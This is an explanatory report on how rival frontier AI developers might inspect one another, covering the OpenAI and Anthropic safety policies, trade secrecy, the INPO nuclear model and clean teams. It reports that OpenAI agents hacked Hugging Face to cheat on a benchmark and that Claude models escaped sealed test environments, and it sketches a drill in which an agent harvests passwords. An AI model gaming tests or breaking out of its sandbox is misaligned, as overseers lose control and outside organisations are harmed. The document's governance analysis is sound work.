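# Peer monitoring among rival frontier AI developers and the barrier of trade secrecy

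## What rival AI developers would have to show one another, and why the question arose

In peer monitoring, firms in one industry check one another's conduct, either directly or through a body they run together. American nuclear power operators do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have no such inspection body. Yet two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have safety policies whose requirements depend partly on what their rivals are doing, which neither company can see very well.

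Trade secrecy and antitrust law make it hard for rival developers to inspect one another's work. A trade secret is information that has economic value because rivals do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's design, size and cost are typical examples. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), even the outside experts who review the company's risk reports may not disclose such information. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, for instance by fixing prices or limiting what they produce. Unlike trade secrecy, which protects a company from its rivals, antitrust law protects everyone else from the company and its rivals acting together, so a developer willing to open its files to a competitor could still have a legal reason not to.

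### Exchanging information, testing models, inspecting practices

The phrase "peer monitoring" can refer to three activities, and they differ a good deal in how much a company must reveal.

The mildest form of peer monitoring is exchanging information. A developer tells its competitors about a newly found weakness, a dangerous capability or an accident. It decides what to tell them, and they have to take its account largely on trust. Leading developers already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit.

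Testing a rival's model requires less trust. In a cross-evaluation, two developers run their own safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Each then has its own evidence of how the other's model behaves, but only for the version it received and under the test conditions. It learns little about how the other company uses its models internally or who at that company can copy them.

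Those matters become visible only when someone inspects a rival's practices. The nuclear industry does this through peer review, in which a team that includes staff from other member firms makes a scheduled visit. A team visiting an AI company would need to examine the company's internal evaluations, internal deployment and security.

Internal evaluations are the tests that a developer runs on its own models. The obvious document to request is the Capabilities Report described in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before OpenAI deploys a model that falls under the framework, it runs automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. Staff compile the results, along with any observations that affect how to read them, and submit them to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee recommends what to do, but the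 chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may do so without the committee. An inspector with both the report and the decision could check whether the decision followed from the report. OpenAI may redact or summarise the public version to protect intellectual property.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. To check it, an inspector would need the record of what the models did. Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI-development activity and uses AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. An inspector could ask for a month of alerts and for what the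 staff did about each. Sharing such records with a rival is difficult because a log of everything that goes on in AI development also records the research.

Access to model weights is a good test case for security, because anyone who copies these numerical parameters has the trained model. Anthropic's (2026) published list of planned controls includes multi-party authorisation, under which an employee needs a colleague's approval to reach the weights. The employee must also give a justification and use a hardware key, and access is temporary. An inspector could check this by watching an engineer try to get in without approval. This would reveal almost nothing about how the model works, though it would show a competitor where the access controls are.

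### Safety policies that depend on rivals

When OpenAI announced its current framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of this statement and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence.

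The framework's clause is more restrictive than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

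That last condition is hard to meet without knowing the rival's safeguards. For its ordinary deployment decisions, OpenAI's committee considers other companies' models using "any public evidence" of their safeguards. Public evidence may be enough to judge a chatbot's filters, which anyone can probe, but it is a poor way to judge who could steal the model's weights.

OpenAI has since begun replacing the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewrite followed signs that Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, was nearing Critical, the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold, but still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. The clause about rivals also covers Critical systems, so it applies to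 the most dangerous models OpenAI expects anyone to build.

Anthropic's policy changed more sharply. The company had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, citing a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, gives a further justification. The old policy required very burdensome measures, or even a pause, at high levels of capability, which gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached them.

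Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises that depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and will delay until it can. Third, if a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

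To keep these promises, Anthropic would need information about its rivals. To judge its lead, it needs to know about models they have not released. It also needs to see the safety arguments of every relevant competitor, since the condition is unmet if even one doesn't share them. To judge whether a safeguard is affordable, it needs some idea of what the rival paid. Product plans and costs are standard examples of competitively sensitive information, which could reduce competition if rivals shared it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether one of these scenarios applies.

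The promises remain in force in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). The company has added that they do not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances. It says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, which is welcome but does not commit it to pausing.

A lack of information about rivals has opposite effects under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. OpenAI can relax its requirements only after confirming that a rival's safeguards are weak, so without that confirmation they stay in place. Anthropic has promised to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so the promise does not bind it when that evidence is missing. Peer monitoring would give Anthropic's promise some force. It could also, at least on paper, give OpenAI the proof it needs to lower its standards, so knowing more about rivals may not always improve safety.

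In a June 2026 essay quoted in Felstead (2026), *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would merely change who was in front. Felstead cites a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to suspend training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused because, Felstead argues, none could be confident the others would follow.

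Events in the autumn complicate that explanation. OpenAI wrote in November that it was pausing some internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* describes a six-week delay that the company plans to keep until January and will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress. So developers will sometimes hold back without proof that their rivals are doing the same. But these delays are short, and each company can end its own whenever it likes. They don't show whether either would wait for a year while a competitor pulled ahead, and the case for mutual verification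 rests mostly on the suspicion that it would not. Anthropic evidently regards the question as open. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap of 19 October in which the company treats the speed of research as a policy problem separate from the safeguards on any one model.

### The summer incidents and the September pledges

Until the summer of 2026, much of this dispute was about hypothetical rivals and models. In July, OpenAI's internal agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be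 sealed, and had entered the real systems of outside organisations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, documented the Hugging Face incident alongside the research group Redwood Research, and by early October it was investigating the Anthropic incidents. According to Tahiti Infos, Google and Meta have also reported that models in testing took steps their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, so far without significant consequences.

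These failures occurred during testing, when competitors ordinarily see nothing. A rival testing the public version of ChatGPT would probably have missed them too. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public version's setup. To find the problem, a rival would have had to examine how OpenAI ran its models internally.

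The incidents also strengthen the case for simply exchanging information. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated computing environment) alone, and it now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Four companies reported similar trouble within a few months, and a prompt, detailed account from the first could plausibly have helped the others avoid some of it.

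The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction, prompted the companies' leaders to offer access to outsiders in September. Ough (2026) describes their response in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring a team of third-party safety evaluators into the company's offices, with desks, access badges and access to its training and safety procedures. The evaluators would be free to publish key findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's editorial control. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, expressed support.

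OpenAI followed with its own plan to let private and non-profit organisations assess its models from training through to public release, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported on 24 September. The assessors may examine OpenAI's safety arguments, its most important safeguards, its models' dangerous capabilities and any serious incident in which a model acted against its developers' intentions, within limits that include protecting intellectual property.

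Promises of this kind warrant some caution. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. He also suggests that Amodei's proposal may last longer because it could help fend off legislation, which is a reason to expect some form of access, but not necessarily thorough access. Much will depend on the terms on which evaluators work, which the companies still largely set.

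The pledges by Amodei and Altman would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its systems, documents or staff. Neither man offered such access to the other's employees, so a rival would learn only what the evaluators chose to publish, at the same time as everyone else. Anthropic might learn enough this way to judge whether OpenAI is careful, but it is less likely to learn how far ahead OpenAI is.

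### Who should do the looking

There are four competing views on this. The first is that developers should inspect one another, as nuclear operators do, because people who run similar systems are best able to spot bad practices. No developer has fully endorsed this view, but Anthropic came close in June when it wrote, in the passage Felstead quotes, about labs each verifying that the others had stopped.

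Others would have a neutral intermediary receive confidential information from every company and pass on only what the companies have agreed to release. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have outlined a scheme of this type. In one version, which Felstead describes, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and calls a pause when one fails.

A third group looks to the state because a public inspector can compel answers and has no product to sell. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate, possibly under national regulation. In the meantime, it favours voluntary review by independent bodies. Its chief executive, Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous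 AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to solve collective action problems and sees a role for public bodies such as CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

The remaining view is that rivals should stay apart, because companies that know one another's plans can agree to slow down for their own benefit and claim they did it for safety. Felstead raises this concern but still favours a narrow legal path for cooperation on safety, with conditions to stop it from becoming "cover for ordinary collusion".

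## The case for labs inspecting one another, on the nuclear model

The main precedent for people who want AI developers to inspect one another is the US nuclear power industry. In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and its teams were soon inspecting every plant.

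The companies acted largely out of self-interest. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed history of the change, takes its title from the executives' belief that a disaster at any one plant would drag down the whole industry. A careful utility had good reason to worry about careless operators hundreds of miles away, but before INPO it had no way to identify them.

Operators also had an advantage over the government as inspectors. In 2010, a presidential body, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It pointed out that few people have the necessary expertise in such industries and that the government can't match their private salaries. INPO pays industry rates and borrows many of its inspectors from operators.

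### How an INPO review works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. In 2010 a typical team had about 20 people, according to the National Commission. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. So roughly two-thirds of the team normally worked for nuclear companies. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) adds that a team also includes a senior industry executive as an adviser and some of the host utility's staff. In 2006 the industry lent more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.

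The process takes five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. The team first spends two weeks studying data sent by the plant. On site, its members watch people work in operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection and training. They observe control-room crews during simulator exercises and, if the timing allows, watch a reactor start up or shut down. They also look at matters that no single department is responsible for, such as whether staff put up with faulty equipment and whether managers act on bad news.

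INPO wrote its standards with the industry's help, and they often go beyond what the law requires. It avoids writing its reports as checklists so that plants don't aim at ticking boxes. This leaves much to the inspectors' judgement, which is one reason inspections include people who run similar plants.

At the end, the team briefs the utility's chief executive in person. The written report lists strengths and areas for improvement, and the team often conveys more intuitive worries orally. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a "substantially reduced" margin of safety). Around 2010, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

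Once a year, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and shows them the grade of every site. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a trade article, describes this as a forced ranking from best to worst. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1, the top grade. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told a reporter, according to an article carried by Claims Journal.

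The plant must reply to its report in writing and list the corrections it plans to make. Later teams check whether those corrections worked. Weak plants get extra visits and help from other companies' staff. If a utility will not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which it had never done by 2007.

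Most of these details date from 2007 to 2011, and INPO has changed its methods since. The Utilities Service Alliance (2019) described a trial at the Prairie Island plant in which the full team spent one week on site and a second in Atlanta, where INPO is based, before a smaller group returned to test the findings. But IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union branch, reported a two-week visit by 20 evaluators in the older format, though it gave the rating scale as 1 to 4.

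### What gives a private rating force

INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. Its ratings matter partly because executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, and partly because of outside pressure.

Nuclear operators insure against damage to their own plants, and the cost of outages, through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company. NEIL's staff may read INPO's ratings at its office but not take copies, and NEIL charges less to insure highly rated sites. It also requires each operator to be an active INPO member or show how it will get equivalent oversight. The National Commission reported that no operator had ever tried the alternative, and that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO.

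The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also backs INPO. The NRC inspects plants itself and can order them to shut down. INPO does not routinely send it individual evaluations, but encourages plants to let NRC staff read them on site. INPO also tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant, and if a utility fails to report a defect as the law requires, INPO must make sure the report is made. An executive who ignores INPO therefore risks the NRC finding out.

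Liability law gives operators a further reason to watch one another. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the law of AI disasters, explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to it. On its own, a cap would make operators less careful. But since 1975 the insurance has included a shared layer. If the damage exceeds the cover on the plant that had the accident, every reactor operator in the country owes a contribution, which now exceeds $100 million per reactor. A utility can thus be billed for a mistake by a company it doesn't control, and INPO gives it some influence over that company.

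### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, became the symbol of INPO's power in the late 1980s, but the detailed history is less flattering to INPO. Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out that history in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. They returned early, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. The company's managers were defensive. In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, and Pate met the chief executive privately to complain that the plant hadn't trained its staff on similar errors at other plants. In October 1986 INPO saw some progress and improved the rating to 4.

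On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. The agency blamed both inattentive operators and managers who had failed to notice and correct the problem.

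The National Commission wrote that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown and that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. Pate's letter contradicts the first claim, since Peach Bottom remained open for more than a year after receiving a 5. It gives little support to the second, since Pate attributed the order to the sleeping operators. The NRC had also seen the decline, and had criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report.

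INPO had more success after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on recovery. The company put most of the blame on the plant's operators, while INPO and the panel blamed head office. In September 1987 INPO's evaluators rated the plant 5 again. In December INPO asked to see the company's own investigation, and the company refused. Pate replied that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and a member of his staff was given access for a day. He found a seven-inch stack of papers from interviews with staff and contractors. Witnesses described a control room in which everyone was asleep, and operators who played video games and fought with rubber bands.

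Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, quotes Pate's conclusion that "major changes in the corporate culture" were necessary and that the company's reorganisation would not achieve them. John Austin resigned as president of Philadelphia Electric on 3 February 1988, days after the company forwarded Pate's letter, and other executives also lost their jobs. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest until then, and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the newspaper's later article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

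Peer inspectors had recognised the trouble more than two years before the shutdown and had repeatedly told the right people about it, at first in private and with little effect. INPO's criticism brought down the management only with the help of a regulator that had the power to close the plant. The episode supports having peers diagnose problems, but gives little support for relying on them alone.

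### Reports that the public cannot read

INPO originally sent every plant's evaluation to the whole industry. It stopped in the 1980s because it thought plant staff would speak more openly if only their own company received the report. Members now agree not to share evaluations outside the company or use what they learn from INPO for commercial advantage, and to keep INPO documents out of litigation where they can. If a visit yields a lesson for other plants, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the plant it visited.

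Courts have let INPO keep some of its reports private even after it gave them to the government. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by Ralph Nader, asked the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act for INPO's reports on safety incidents at nuclear plants. INPO had given the NRC these reports voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court held that commercial information supplied voluntarily is confidential if its owner would not customarily release it to the public. The court was concerned that companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information to the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and changed the wider legal test in 2019, but the Act still protects information that its owner keeps private and supplies under an assurance of privacy. An American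 peer review body for AI could probably share findings with a federal agency on similar terms.

One objection is that this secrecy shields operators from scrutiny by the people who live near their plants. In the mid-1980s, a panel of utility executives proposed that INPO publicly name the best plants and those in need of special attention, but the industry refused. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also wanted operators to publicly identify chronic poor performers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has faulted INPO for going easy on some plants and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

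INPO can reasonably reply that engineers will admit fewer problems if they expect to read about them in a newspaper, and that the public can still consult the NRC's inspection findings. But this reply works only because there is a public inspector. If AI developers adopted confidential peer review without one, outsiders would have to trust that the reviews had taken place.

### Better plants, and how much INPO had to do with it

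American nuclear plants run better than they did in the early 1980s. INPO reports that a typical plant then produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven.

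It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no uninspected plants to compare against, and federal regulation changed after the same accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' own safety culture and the NRC as well as INPO. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to model INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model still depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

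Regular peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had, over years, eaten a deep cavity into the reactor vessel's lid. INPO calls this a defining moment for the industry, and its later evaluations covered every plant's response to it.

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended peer review across borders through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In the United States, as of 2007, a WANO review with foreign operators on the team replaced the INPO evaluation at each station about every six years. WANO is relevant to bringing Chinese and American AI developers into one scheme because it covers plants in countries that share no regulator. But membership does not guarantee safety, since the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi was a member when three reactors there melted down in 2011.

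INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. Dozens of companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new types of reactor in the United States. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, thought it too early to commit to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supports, hoped to join within the year. INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven further companies, so some of the reluctance may be a matter of timing.

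The NRC plans to inspect power plants less because it considers the industry's own safety culture strong. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The government would therefore rely more on a body that new companies are free to ignore. A start-up that has designed but not built a reactor lacks the experience of INPO's founders, who had just seen what one accident could do to all of them.

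### The argument for carrying the model over

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), AI governance researchers who borrow from nuclear power have often looked at its regulator, liability rules and accident reporting systems. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) look instead at what companies have done together, and draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that consortia of companies have been key to improving safety in both industries, and that similar initiatives could address new risks from AI by using developers' own expertise and resources without burdening them excessively.

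The strongest argument for having labs inspect one another is their expertise. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a test of its ability to help build a biological weapon. The model may be incapable, or the staff may not have tried hard to get it to succeed. Someone who recently ran the same kind of test at another company is well placed to tell the difference. A government could hire such people, but it would have to compete for them with the companies it was inspecting.

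Visitors also take ideas home. If an engineer had spent two weeks examining a rival's test environments before the July break-in at Hugging Face, she would plausibly have gone back and checked her own employer's. Reliabilityweb gives a small nuclear example from 2006, when a reactor specialist from Exelon spent a week helping a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor, with his managers' full support.

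Peer review would also supply some of the information that the developers' own safety policies require. A rating shown only to chief executives could give Anthropic some of the evidence it needs to keep its promise to match competitors' protections, without anyone handing over the underlying files. The rating would help less with the promise to delay, which depends on who is ahead.

One difficulty is timing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, notes that many industries accepted rigorous inspection only after serious incidents. American drug makers, for example, did not need approval to sell a medicine until after a toxic one had killed over 100 people in 1937. But leaders of the early aviation industry, the paper adds, championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal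 safety standards. Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, yet it led to the creation of INPO. AI developers might decide that last summer's incidents are warning enough.

### An illustration: two weeks inside an AI developer

No AI developer has hosted a visit of this kind, so the following example is invented. It follows INPO's timetable and assumes that the host keeps the sort of reports and logs that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their policies.

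The team has 18 members. Six are permanent staff of the inspection body, six are on long loan from several developers, and six have come from other developers for this visit only. Two weeks before the visit, the host sends its latest safety reports, a list of the models in internal use, a record of recent incidents, and the names of the people who can stop a training run.

On day 1, after meeting the chief executive, the team picks two models to follow, one that the company has released and one that it uses only internally, and collects the documents behind each decision to deploy. On day 2, three visitors sit with the evaluation staff while they repeat a test for dangerous cybersecurity skills. The visitors ask which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and whether anyone had trained it to do better at the task. They have all seen tests that were too easy to reveal anything, or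 so badly set up that no model could pass.

On day 3 the team takes 50 random alerts from last month's monitoring of internal models and traces each from the first warning to the final decision, including those that arrived outside working hours. On day 4, to test protections against theft, an engineer tries to copy a checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) without a colleague's approval. The team also chooses five people who recently left the company and checks that their access has ended. On day 5 the team runs a harmless program in a supposedly sealed test environment to see whether it can reach the internet.

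The second week begins with a drill, which takes the place of the nuclear simulator. Only two people at the host know about it in advance. On the morning of day 6, the monitoring system shows an agent collecting passwords it does not need. The team records how long someone takes to notice, who has authority to stop the agent, and whether that person hesitates because an important experiment would stop too.

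On day 7 the team interviews junior researchers and engineers in private. It asks each of them about the last time a safety concern delayed something, and what happened to the person who raised it. On day 8 the team compares the safety committee's advice with what the chief executive decided, and asks the board how it would learn of a disagreement between them. The team writes up its findings on day 9, and the host's staff correct factual mistakes but have no say over the conclusions.

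On day 10 the team leader briefs the chief executive. She reports that the monitoring is good but the drill went badly, because two people each thought the other had the authority to stop the agent. She adds, without putting it in writing, that several researchers seemed afraid of the head of one department. The inspection body issues a rating some weeks later, after comparing the findings with those from other companies. The host replies with a plan, and a smaller team returns after three months to repeat the drill.

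Even this visit, which avoids training methods and future products as far as possible, would show the visitors some of what the host is building.

### What AI lacks

Money would be the smallest obstacle. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, which a few frontier developers could easily afford between them. The institutions around INPO would be harder to reproduce.

No American agency has the licensing power over frontier models that the NRC has over reactors. If an AI developer had behaved as Philadelphia Electric did before March 1987, its peers could have done little more than keep writing letters. AI developers also don't depend on an insurer like NEIL, which can make cover conditional on membership. Nor do they share liability, so one company's disaster would not automatically cost the others money and might even bring them customers. Governments or the companies could create these arrangements,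 but a peer review body that started without them would have to rely on embarrassment and goodwill. Simpson and colleagues evidently do not expect industry to manage alone, since two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators.

AI technology is also less settled than nuclear power. American reactors use a few known designs, and INPO has spent decades refining its standards for running them. AI developers do not yet agree on what a good safety case looks like, and their methods change quickly. An inspection every two years would miss generations of models. Inspectors would have to visit more often, or a small group would have to stay on site between visits. Both options would require more of the people developers least want to lend.

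The two industries also differ in the number of companies. INPO had 26 member utilities in 2010, with 66 sites, so it could assemble a team from many employers and publish a lesson without revealing where it came from. There are only a handful of frontier developers. Everyone on a visiting team would work for a close rival or have done so recently, and if a company's name were removed from an incident report, the other four or five chief executives would soon work out which company it was.

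## The case for a neutral go-between, using clean teams and pooled reporting

Supporters of a neutral intermediary think AI companies can check on one another without learning one another's secrets. They argue that a developer usually needs to know only whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, not how they work. A third party could examine every company's files and share only its judgement of the safeguards. Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor would work this way.

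A neutral go-between would suit OpenAI's condition for relaxing its requirements and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections. Both depend on something close to a yes-or-no question about rivals' safeguards, and an answer from a trustworthy source would be enough.

Companies in other industries already use go-betweens when they want to buy a competitor, spot hazards across an industry, or warn one another about attackers. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that EU guidelines accept clean teams and independent trustees for information exchange in any context, not only mergers. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, list mutual monitoring as one way AI companies could build trust, and think careful design can keep such cooperation within EU law.

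### How a clean team works

A company that wants to buy a competitor has to look at its contracts, costs and plans before settling on a price. If the deal collapses, the two go back to competing, and the would-be buyer knows things about its rival that a competitor shouldn't. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust agency, cites two merging hair-transplant companies whose chief executives had told each other about price floors and future products.

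The usual precaution is a clean team, which is a small, named group that may see the sensitive material and report only filtered conclusions to its own side. Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) sets out the rules for such a team in the investment firm EQT's possible takeover of Intertek, a British testing and inspection company. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Clean Team Confidentiality Agreement* (2024) is closer to what AI developers would need, because three bidders for the British investment platform contributed people to one team.

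Intertek and EQT list their clean team members by name and job. Nobody may join who works on pricing, sales, marketing or research and development in areas where the two companies compete, though the companies can agree in writing to limited exceptions. Each side can object to people the other wants to add, but twelve hours of silence counts as agreement. Employees sign a statement that they will follow the rules. The FTC advises that outside lawyers vet every member, including those added later.

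The written protocol limits what clean team members may do with the information. The company that owns a document decides, in good faith, whether it is sensitive enough to restrict to the team. If so, the company can put it in an online data room, in a separate folder that only the team can open. The FTC suggests preventing people from downloading or emailing documents there.

When members want to report to colleagues outside the team, they must first send the draft to competition lawyers at an outside firm, who cut or combine details until it is no longer commercially sensitive. Under Intertek's agreement, if this can't be done, the information stays inside the team. The lawyers act for the side that receives the information, but AI developers would probably want someone independent to do the filtering.

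Clean team members can remember what they read in a data room, so some deals also restrict their later work. If the Intertek deal falls through, members must return or destroy their documents within ten working days and are barred from competing work for twelve months. Hargreaves Lansdown set a minimum of six months, or longer if the information could still affect competition.

Two features of merger practice would suit AI developers badly. First, Intertek's agreement lets either side withhold any information for any reason. That can work in a merger because a company that hopes to sell itself has a reason to open its files. A developer facing an awkward inspection would be much more tempted to use such a clause, so a safety protocol would have to leave it out. Second, merger teams are temporary. If the deal succeeds, the companies combine and no longer need to keep secrets from each other.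 AI developers would still be rivals after every inspection, so each inspection, like a failed merger, would leave a group of people holding information that the companies still need to keep from each other.

### Pooling airline data through MITRE

American aviation has a permanent go-between. Since 2007, competing airlines have pooled confidential safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, pays for the programme, but MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds their data. According to NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, this arrangement reassures operators who worry about privacy.

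The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), a federal audit, describes how airlines pool safety data. They contribute digital flight recordings and voluntary reports in which staff admit to safety violations without fear of punishment. The airlines remove anything that identifies the crew or the company before sending the data to MITRE, which combines it with data from other sources, including public ones. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis. The board sends the findings to a joint safety team of government and industry, which decides whether action is needed.

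An airline can log in and compare its own record with an average for similar airlines. EU competition guidelines similarly recommend that members of a data pool see only their own data and the combined result, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*

By January 2013 ASIAS could draw on more than 136,000 staff reports and recordings of over nine million flights. HSToday reported that 41 airlines were taking part by September 2020 and that, by the FAA's count, they accounted for 99 per cent of air carrier operations.

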